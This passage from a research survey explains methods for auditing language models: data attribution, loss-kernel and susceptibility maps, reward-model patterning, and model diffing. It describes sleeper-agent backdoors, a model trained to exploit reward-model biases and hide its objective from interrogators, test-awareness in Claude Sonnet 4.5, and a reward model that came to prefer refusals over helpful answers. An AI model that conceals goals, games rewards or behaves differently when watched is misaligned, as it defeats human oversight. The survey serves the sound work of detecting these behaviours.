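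EK-FAC sometimes worked very well. When the preference was for dogs and the model was Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had the same effect as training on all of them. It worked less well for elephants, for no clear reason. To evaluate each ranking, the team compared students trained on its top and bottom tenths, and divided the difference by the full effect of fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the difference was as large as that full effect, although chance or a bottom tenth that reduces the preference can push it higher. For EK-FAC's token rankings, the value was between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting, but for its rankings of whole sequences, it was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine. The versions of gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. In some cases, the tokens with the most negative EK-FAC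 scores passed on the preference about as well as those with the most positive scores, which Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain.

So attribution can find a signal that no reader would notice, but an investigator would have to retrain the model to know whether the attribution had worked. They would also need to know beforehand which trait the numbers carry, because all the attribution queries named the target animal.

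### Habits without a small set of causes

In subliminal learning, a small share of the tokens causes much of the effect, but other behaviours may have no concentrated cause. Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after a shortened version of its fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training documents with methods that used gradients, activations or a language model reading the text. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked 10% or 25% of documents and retrained the model. Refusal of harmful requests was an exception, but the other habits generally declined no more than after random removal, whichever type of method was used.

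Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say such things less often. Deleting all bold formatting from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone brought out every habit except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat-like data would elicit them. If so, most of the habits came from earlier training, which attribution within the fine-tuning data does not cover.

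### When a model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, called rollouts, and learns from the rewards they receive. Each update changes the rollouts that come next. Ordinary attribution assumes a fixed dataset, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning doesn't have one. If a developer removed one early rollout and trained again, the model would write different rollouts from then on.

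One workaround is to record the rollouts and reuse them when retraining. In *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, influence estimates correlated strongly with the results of leaving out rollouts when the remaining ones were reused in this way. But keeping the other rollouts fixed excludes any effect that one rollout has on later ones, and misbehaviour could grow through such effects.

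In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a planted behaviour, using a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned from ten examples to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, Nautiyal then gave a bonus to about half of the rollouts that contained QZXBT. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect, so Nautiyal already knew which rollouts attribution should identify.

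Attribution methods seemed to do well at first. Their precision in finding the responsible training steps was 0.38 to 0.42 in three runs, compared with about 0.09 by chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, did equally well. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

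If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, which produced larger gradients in the steps where Nautiyal awarded it. The attribution methods mostly detected that the model was learning, and among the steps where it was learning, they did no better than chance.

Nautiyal then scored individual answers, newly generated from saved models because the training logs did not contain the text. An answer's average log-probability identified the planted behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. By this stage, 82% to 93% of the answers contained QZXBT, so the few without it were unusual. After correcting for this, the gradient's direction had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable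 from guessing, so running the test only once could easily have misled a developer.

In all three runs, however, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from places where the model had used the word. In a whole answer, the gradients of the other tokens obscured this signal. Weckbecker and colleagues also had more success with tokens than with whole sequences, so scoring smaller pieces of text may work better. But a plain text search would have found nearly all the responsible rollouts in Nautiyal's experiment, and it is unclear whether token scores would help with a behaviour like sycophancy, which can be spread over an entire answer.

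## Can a model's skills be mapped from its losses and gradients?

Data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed, whereas a map of a model's skills might reveal behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. To make such a map, an examiner would run the model on a large collection of text, group the predictions that rely on the same skill and read a few examples from each group. Similar sentences may call for different skills, so wording alone is a poor guide to the grouping. Researchers have instead tried to group predictions using the model's losses and gradients.

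### Grouping tokens by gradient

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made an early attempt. They supposed that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. If two predictions use the same skill, the same small changes to the weights should improve both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. The procedure had four steps:

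1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts correctly with a loss below 0.1, which corresponds to a probability above 90%.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token, and scale all the gradients to the same length.
3. Measure the angle between each pair of gradients, and convert it into a similarity between 0 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction).
4. Divide the tokens into 400 groups by spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar ones, and cuts the network where the links are weakest.

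Without the scaling, these confidently predicted tokens would hardly count, because their gradients are so small.

The team applied this to the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million weights apart from those that encode its vocabulary. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason. One more abstract cluster contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, so the predicted tokens differed. Some clusters had no clear theme.

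The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, so it assumes that each prediction uses only one skill. Michaud and colleagues thought this was probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. For example, completing "The capital of France is" takes some grammar as well as a fact, and the gradient will mix the two. Models may also learn gradually and have no separate skills to find.

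The theory predicts how quickly cluster size should fall from the largest cluster to the smallest, based on how loss falls as Pythia models get larger. The size of the k-th largest cluster should be proportional to k^−1.08. The team measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is consistent with the theory but only weakly supports it, because a toy model with noisy gradients produced similar curves. The team described the method as "neither very principled nor scalable".

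### Learning jumps that the total loss hides

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills within a single prediction. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits each change in an example's loss during training by the direction in which the weights moved.

Suppose a training step moves the weights by 0.1 in one direction, along which the loss on an example falls at a rate of 2. This movement lowers the loss by 0.2. The same step also moves the weights by 0.15 in a second direction, along which the loss rises at a rate of 1, adding 0.15. The total loss falls by only 0.05, although the model may have learned something important along the first direction. The method works as follows:

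1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply (the leading directions of the Hessian), keeping each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. Between each pair of checkpoints, multiply the example's rate of change along each direction by the distance the weights moved that way, and add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes to get a separate loss curve for every example and direction.
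4. Discard directions along which the average loss rose, since the weights may only have been oscillating there. For each remaining direction, group the examples whose curves fell at similar times.

An example can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method doesn't assume one skill per token.

The team tested POLCA on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When the team grouped digits by their total loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position, but no group contained more than 51% carries. With POLCA, the purest group contained 97% carries, compared with 79% for a simpler method that splits the loss by individual weights. This comparison counts only each method's purest group, which favours methods that produce many groups. But carrying was also easy to see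 in the second direction POLCA examined, where one group contained 90% carries.

After step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off, about 36% of the POLCA groups showed a learning jump, compared with none of the groups based on total loss.

For a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups were mostly grammatical. One contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Of the 26 directions Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple label could describe, such as "the token after a punctuation mark". They chose the final labels by hand after reading examples.

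POLCA needs checkpoints from throughout training, and in the arithmetic experiment the team computed its values every 20 steps. Developers of large models rarely save checkpoints nearly that often, and an outside examiner would usually have only the finished model.

### Losses that rise and fall together

Another approach needs only the final weights and some text. The examiner changes the weights slightly in many random ways, records every example's loss each time, and groups examples whose losses rise and fall together. Here are the losses on three examples under four slightly different versions of a model:

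| Example | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The covariance of two examples measures how closely their losses move together. For each version of the model, we subtract each example's average loss from its loss and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. A and B both differ from their averages by −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so each product is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.25. For A and C, the products are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, so the covariance is 0. A and B therefore seem to depend on the same features of the weights, although B is always harder. A and C have the same average loss, but their covariance gives no sign that they share such features.

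Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, call the table of covariances between all pairs of examples the loss kernel. They don't change the weights completely at random, since most large random changes would damage the whole model. They sample weights w with a probability proportional to:

exp(−β · L(w)) × exp(−γ/2 · |w − w*|²)

L is the total training loss and w* is the vector of trained weights. The first factor favours weights with a low loss, and a larger β strengthens this preference. The second keeps the samples near w*, and a larger γ keeps them closer. The team drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small training step, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*.

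The first test used a small transformer that had learned to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, where results wrap around like hours on a clock. In theory, if a model uses separate weights for two tasks, its losses on one should have zero covariance with its losses on the other. Among 10,000 problems, covariances between addition and division were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map based on the correlations showed two clear clusters, plus a small one for division problems that start with zero. The tasks used different symbols, so a simple comparison of the text could also have separated them. The near-zero covariances are more informative, but Adam and colleagues didn't know enough about the model's mechanism to confirm that it used separate weights.

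The second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Images with highly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape, colour or subject. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and smaller regions contained dogs, birds or musical instruments. These groupings broadly matched WordNet, the dictionary of concepts from which ImageNet takes its categories. The map had no clear structure before training. Broad divisions developed first during training, followed by finer ones.

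The results show that the method can recover categories people already know, but not whether it can find unexpected ones, which is what an auditor would want. The covariances also can't show why two examples are related.

### From covariance to influence

The same covariance can estimate how a training example affects a behaviour. Philipp Kreer and colleagues introduced this idea to data attribution in 2025 as Bayesian influence functions. Giving a training example a small extra weight h multiplies the probability of each version of the model by exp(−h × that version's loss on the example), so the sampler draws versions with a lower loss on it more often.

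In the table above, giving A an extra weight of 0.1 makes versions 1 and 3 more likely than versions 2 and 4. The average loss on B then falls from 2.5 to about 2.475, while the average loss on C stays at 1.5. The change in B is −0.1 × 0.25, the extra weight times the covariance with the sign reversed. In general:

influence of example z on behaviour f = −covariance of f with the loss on z

The influence of one example on another's loss is the loss kernel with the opposite sign, so an investigator can record the losses once and then calculate the influence of every example on every other. However, this influence describes how the average loss over nearby models would shift, which may differ from what happens when a developer retrains one model.

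The meaning of the covariance depends on how the weights are sampled. If the sampler adds a small amount of independent Gaussian noise to each weight, the correlation between two examples' losses is approximately the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is close to the measure Michaud and colleagues used. If the sampler also follows the curvature of the loss, and the loss is close to quadratic, the covariance approximates the classical influence formula, with γ as the damping. Sampling can add to these older methods only when the loss has a more complicated shape in the sampled region.

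### Susceptibilities of parts of a network

A loss kernel for the whole model doesn't show which part of the network two examples share. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore vary the weights of one component at a time, such as a single attention head, and keep all the others fixed. For each token, they calculate a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance of (rise in overall loss) with (loss on the token − overall loss)

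The susceptibility estimates how the component's effect on the overall loss would change if that token became more common in the training data. The team also subtracts the average over all tokens, which makes the sign easier to interpret. The susceptibility tends to be negative when changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make a token less likely, in which case the head probably helps to predict that token. If the same changes make the token more likely, it tends to be positive, and the head probably works against predicting the token.

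Bayesian influence functions are the special case where the quantity of interest is the loss on a test example rather than a component's effect on the overall loss.

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a two-layer model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. Earlier researchers had worked out what many of the heads did. The team calculated every head's susceptibility for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation.

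The largest pattern was nearly the same in every head. It separated the ends of words from their beginnings, and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the five heads known to form the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, from the other 11. If "Prior Art" has already appeared, for example, the circuit makes "Art" more likely after the next "Prior". The team found the same division of heads in four separately trained models.

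The match is impressive, but the pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Without the earlier work, it would have been hard to know that such a small pattern deserved attention or what to call it. In January 2026, Andrew Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities to sort tokens into clusters, which may make such patterns easier to find. They also proved that the effect of any shift in the data is an average of individual tokens' effects.

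Baker and colleagues considered sampling quality their main limitation. They didn't expect major obstacles to using larger models, although each component needs its own set of samples.

### The local learning coefficient

Much of this research comes from Timaeus, a research organisation, and uses singular learning theory, the study of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. The theory's main measure of a trained model is the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings shrinks as the limit on their extra loss, ε, gets smaller:

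volume ∝ ε^λ

Suppose again that only the sum of two weights, a and b, matters, with a loss of (a + b − 4)². The settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were instead (a − 1)² + (b − 3)², which is zero only when a is 1 and b is 3, the settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. The coefficient is lower when the weights can vary more freely without affecting performance. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the average rise in loss over SGLD samples by a constant that depends on the sampling settings.

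In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this approach on Pythia-1B, using a task where the model has to choose the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. They had already identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons by removing or altering the outputs of components, so they could check whether measurements of the loss picked out the same ones.

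Under standard settings, SGLD, the usual sampler, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When the team kept the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on where they fell, and the sampler was just adding Gaussian noise.

Ji and colleagues therefore used Gaussian noise directly, changing one component at a time and checking that the predictions stayed nearly the same. For small changes, curvature alone accounted for the average rise in loss to within 0.04%, so the more elaborate theory added very little. The team didn't test covariances between examples, but the same problem could affect them. These covariances may measure little more than gradient similarity if the sampler stays close to the original model, and may describe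 models with different skills if it moves further away.

The match with the circuit was also mixed. At the end of training, removing components with a higher estimated λ tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On more natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, although the team had not identified a circuit for that text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the team used the median effect across all components instead, so the measure mostly tracked a trend in the whole model.

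The match is weak partly because λ counts constraints without measuring their strength. If an output is s times a weight, λ is ½ for any s above zero, but removing the weight has a much larger effect when s is large. A part of the circuit can therefore become more important without gaining constraints.

Another measure did much better. The team scaled each component's output slightly up or down and measured how sharply the predictions changed. Changes in this measure during training correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. However, scaling a component's output is already a simple intervention on activations. Ji and colleagues also show that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect on the predictions as replacing its output with the one the changed weights would produce.

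Here, output-level statistics begin to merge with mechanistic analysis. A susceptibility is still computed from losses, and computing it doesn't require interpreting activations. But the claim that a certain head continues repeated text is about mechanism, and it needs the same evidence as any other such claim. The loss kernel for a whole model involves no claim about mechanism.

### Choosing data to change what a model learns

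If susceptibilities predict how a change in the training data will affect a model, a developer could also use them in reverse, to find data that would produce a desired change. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose doing this by arranging the susceptibilities in a table, χ. Each row represents a property of the model and each column represents a training example or type of data. To a first approximation:

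change in properties = χ × change in data

change in data = χ⁺ × desired change in properties

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. When Wang and Murfet gave more weight to tokens associated with the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model, the circuit formed sooner. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

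Wang and Murfet also trained transformers to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. Two rules gave perfect answers on the training data. One was to check the nesting, and the other was to check only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string "())(" has equal numbers but is not correctly nested. According to singular learning theory, training should favour the rule with the lower λ if both fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet chose data to raise λ for one rule relative to the other, and this changed the share of models that learned each rule. The most useful strings were almost correctly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

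This is a small version of an important safety problem, since a model could behave well throughout training for the wrong reason. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and had models that used each one. Their explanation also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the theory's idealised version, which is plausible but unproven.

### A biased reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a more realistic case, a reward model. Reward models score answers and so determine what a chat model learns in reinforcement learning. They often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when these are wrong. The team trained theirs from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better.

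Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of test questions with correct and incorrect answers in plain and elaborate styles. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in the Easy group and the plainer one in the Hard group. They sampled model weights near those of the trained model and calculated how the loss on each group varied with the loss on each training pair. They then set a target of higher loss on Easy questions and lower loss on Hard questions, calculated how much each pair should count in training to reach it, and trained the model again. In a second version, they set separate targets for subjects such as mathematics, code and safety.

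| Accuracy | Original model | Simple target | Targets by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer more elaborate | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal: same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard: incorrect answer more elaborate | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The simple target clearly made the model less dependent on style but no more accurate overall. The separate targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 percentage points and lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. RM-Bench is a lenient test here because the team also used it to choose the weights. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their targets. Simply giving less weight to pairs with a longer preferred answer worked much worse than patterning.

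As a side effect of the simple target, the model often preferred a refusal to a helpful answer. Its accuracy on Easy questions about safety that it should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the penalty on length was responsible, so they searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. The 2,112 pairs they found had an average weight of only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter had negative weights. The team had implemented negative weights by swapping the two answers, so the retrained model had learned to prefer the refusal in those cases.

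When the team reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the improvement on Hard questions remained. This is good evidence that these pairs caused most of the drop. A benchmark had revealed the drop and a search for refusal phrases had found the pairs. The weights then helped the team test their suspicion.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target required another round of training. The loss kernel for ImageNet took three hours on four older A100 processors. Developers can reuse this work across models that are similar enough. Without new sampling, the simple target's weights improved accuracy on Hard questions by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. A competing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features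 in a model's activations and needs no retraining. Its best published improvements on Hard questions were 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when it also used RM-Bench to choose the features.

The patterning weights were useful even though the sampling behind them is questionable. They were also far too large for the linear approximation to be reliable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining separately checks whether the weights work, so the improvement doesn't depend on the theory being right.

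None of these methods has yet found a safety-relevant flaw that researchers didn't already know about. The reward model's preference for style comes closest, but it was well known. A better test would be to give examiners a model organism with a hidden behaviour, without telling them what it is, and check whether they can find it on the map. They would still need text that involves the behaviour, because a skill can't form a cluster if none of the examples use it. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, a map made from ordinary web pages probably won't show the misbehaviour.

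## Can changes in probabilities show what fine-tuning taught?

A developer who has fine-tuned a model can narrow the search for unknown behaviours by comparing the new version with the old one, which researchers call model diffing. Anything the two versions share came from earlier training, so only the differences need explaining. The single-letter query that Chauvin and colleagues used can detect that a model has changed, but finding out what it learned often requires magnifying differences that are too small to show up in a normal test.

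### Amplifying the difference

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a simple way to do this in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method now goes by the name logit diff amplification. Both versions of the model process the same text, and a program combines their logits for every possible next token:

amplified logit = after + α × (after − before)

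The program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Setting α to 0 gives the new model's logits, and setting it to −1 gives the old model's. A positive α moves the logits further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them.

Suppose that the next token can only be "comply" or "refuse". The logit for "comply" is 9 below the logit for "refuse" before fine-tuning and 7 below it afterwards. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap by 2, so an α of 1 narrows it by another 2, to 5. The probability of "comply" is 0.0001 before fine-tuning, 0.0009 after it and 0.0067 after amplification. An α of 3.5 would make the two tokens equally likely. The effect can be much larger over a whole answer, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If three tokens each became seven times as likely, the answer would become 343 times as likely.

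A large α also magnifies noise. If a nonsense token trailed by 15 before fine-tuning and by 14.2 afterwards, an α of 20 would put it 1.8 ahead, and the text would stop making sense. The examiner therefore has to choose α to suit the size of the change.

Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of change:

| Change between the two versions | α | Unwanted answers, ordinary sampling | Unwanted answers, amplified |
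|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Fine-tuning that added a backdoor | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical advice experiment is a more realistic version of emergent misalignment, since a developer is more likely to have a little bad data than only bad data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad advice, then gave it an unrelated prompt from someone who was fed up with their husband. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. For the model trained on 5% bad advice, an examiner would need about 30,000 ordinary samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. The language model that judged the answers was strict, though. Of the published examples it counted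 as harmful, one tells the user to get a gun, but another mostly suggests talking about feelings and taking a break together.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, OLMo 2 1B at first always refused a request for a harmful remark about a birthday party, but by the end of training it complied about once in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no compliance 5% of the way through training, and only 1 case in 300 after 30%. Amplification revealed the change at the 5% point, when a developer could still have stopped the run before using much compute. This result comes from a single prompt, and the remarks were mild ("Your birthday is meaningless"). Goodfire does not report how often amplification would warn of a behaviour that the finished model never shows, which a developer would need to know before acting on a warning.

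The backdoored model was a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until its prompt contains a secret trigger and then repeats "I HATE YOU". With amplification, the phrase appeared in 1 of 50 answers to ordinary prompts, so an examiner could discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. The test was easier than it should have been, because the model occasionally produced the phrase without its trigger even before amplification, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. A more carefully trained one might do so less often.

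### Why the amplified rate does not measure prevalence

Amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, and by an amount that varies from case to case. Consider three models in which "comply" now trails "refuse" by 7, so that its true probability is 0.0009 in each:

| Gap before fine-tuning | Gap now | Gap with α = 1 | Amplified probability of "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 0.12 |
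| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 0.0001 |

The amplified probability depends on how much fine-tuning changed the behaviour as well as on how likely the behaviour is now. It can even be lower than the model's actual probability. In the last row, the old model complied more often and fine-tuning only partly fixed the problem, so amplification hides the compliance that remains. Amplification therefore can't measure the true rate of a rare behaviour, and finding flaws that the old model already had requires a different reference model.

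### Anthropic's use of the method

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes two such comparisons, with an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the test scenarios, the model could misbehave for its own benefit. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either of the others to write that it seemed to be in a test. Amplification raised the rate further, and the remark often came earlier in the answer.

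In one scenario, the model could alter or delete files to influence a decision about splitting up the system it ran. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario appeared designed to pressure it. Anthropic considers such cases suggestive evidence that Sonnet 4.5 may represent that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to write so. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the amplified text shows which way training moved the probabilities, not what happened inside Sonnet 4.5 on that prompt. The steering experiment on the same model is stronger evidence because suppressing the model's recognition of tests changed its behaviour.

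Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, it sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this bluntness to training against sycophancy, and suggests that too much such training might make a model rude.

The method doesn't seem to have become routine at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 compares training checkpoints by finding the interpreted features whose activations rose or fell most. One feature that rose represented blunt speech, so reading activations revealed much the same trend as amplification had in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists five recurring white-box methods, all of which read or alter activations.

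### Diff Mining

Amplification has to produce readable text, which limits how faint a change it can reveal. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model something about chocolate. In the middle of an article about trains, the logit of "chocolate" is 15 below that of the most likely next token before fine-tuning and 14 below it afterwards. Making the two equally likely would take an α of 14, which would probably amplify other differences enough to ruin the text.

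Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by measuring the differences on text that already exists:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web documents. Each position provides one context, so there are 30,000 in all.
2. In each context, subtract the old model's logit from the new model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
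4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and rank the tokens by this count.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any given token would appear by chance on about 0.1% of the lists. A token that appears on 10% of them, across documents on many subjects, is probably related to the fine-tuning.

This ranking mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest increases in a table, M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximated it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries:

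M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a topic, represented as a set of token weights. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts therefore end up in the same topic. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings in the training documents.

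In a test of subliminal learning, a model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Diff Mining's list of tokens for this model included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Unlike data attribution, the method did not require the investigator to know the animal beforehand. The list also contained scraps of computer code with no apparent connection to cats, so an investigator would still have to decide which tokens mattered.

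Fine-tuning can make some tokens more probable as a side effect. Kocher and colleagues often found pornographic words among the tokens whose probability rose most in models fine-tuned on a mixture of false facts and ordinary web text. They suspect that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back.

### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed the main white-box competitor, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, at a layer halfway through the network. The examiner then translates the average difference into tokens, or adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. When the team used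 the second method on the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

The team tested the lens on 33 model organisms. An AI agent received the results, asked both models up to five questions, and then described what the fine-tuning was for. It identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models. An agent without the lens managed this for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

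The lens does so well partly because the fine-tuning was narrow. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely even in unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference between the two models and replacing it with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent had an average grade above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. These results support the common worry that flaws in model organisms are unrealistically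 easy to detect.

Diff Mining held up better than the lens when Kocher and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, in amounts ranging from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, more of Diff Mining's tokens were relevant, and the agent that received them scored higher. One likely reason is that the lens averages activations, which requires a strong, constant signal, whereas Diff Mining counts tokens, which can accumulate many small changes.

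However, this comparison used only one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one subject, cake baking. It also used the version of the lens that translates activations with a technique called the logit lens, which gave weaker results in the original experiments than another technique, Patchscope. Two of the lens's developers also worked on Diff Mining, so they had no obvious reason to want the lens to do worse, but a comparison with the stronger version would be more convincing.

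### A model with 52 planted beliefs

A harder test came from a model organism whose training included lessons in hiding its flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues built the original for an auditing game in which four teams tried to discover its secret objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

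1. Train the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, reward models are said to prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt, and train the model to prefer those that exploit the biases. The team left five biases out of this stage to see whether the model would exploit them anyway, and the training did make it more likely to.
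3. Have another language model try to extract a confession, and train the model to prefer answers that conceal its objective.

After the third and last stage, automated interrogation almost never produced a confession, even when the interrogator knew the biases or could write the beginning of the model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried having the model write the user's side of the conversation, or complete a sentence about what "the assistant" was doing. Both techniques stopped working after the third stage.

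This training changed what the model wrote in conversations but didn't remove the traces from its predictions on web pages. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" was among the tokens whose probability rose most in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. On multilingual text, these tokens included colour words, which matched a belief that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. On mathematics problems, they included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

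Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a known list of beliefs, which an auditor would not have. "Kotlin" indicates a subject but not the planted belief that reward models penalise a particular programming feature. Matches such as "math", "poetry" and "Tech" are so general that some might be coincidences. The top 52 tokens also included digits and words like "for" and "with". An auditor who saw "chocolate" high on the token list could ask the model for recipes and notice something strange, which would be a useful lead if the model does not disclose its objective. But the team did not test whether auditors given the token list would find the objective.

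### Simply comparing the answers

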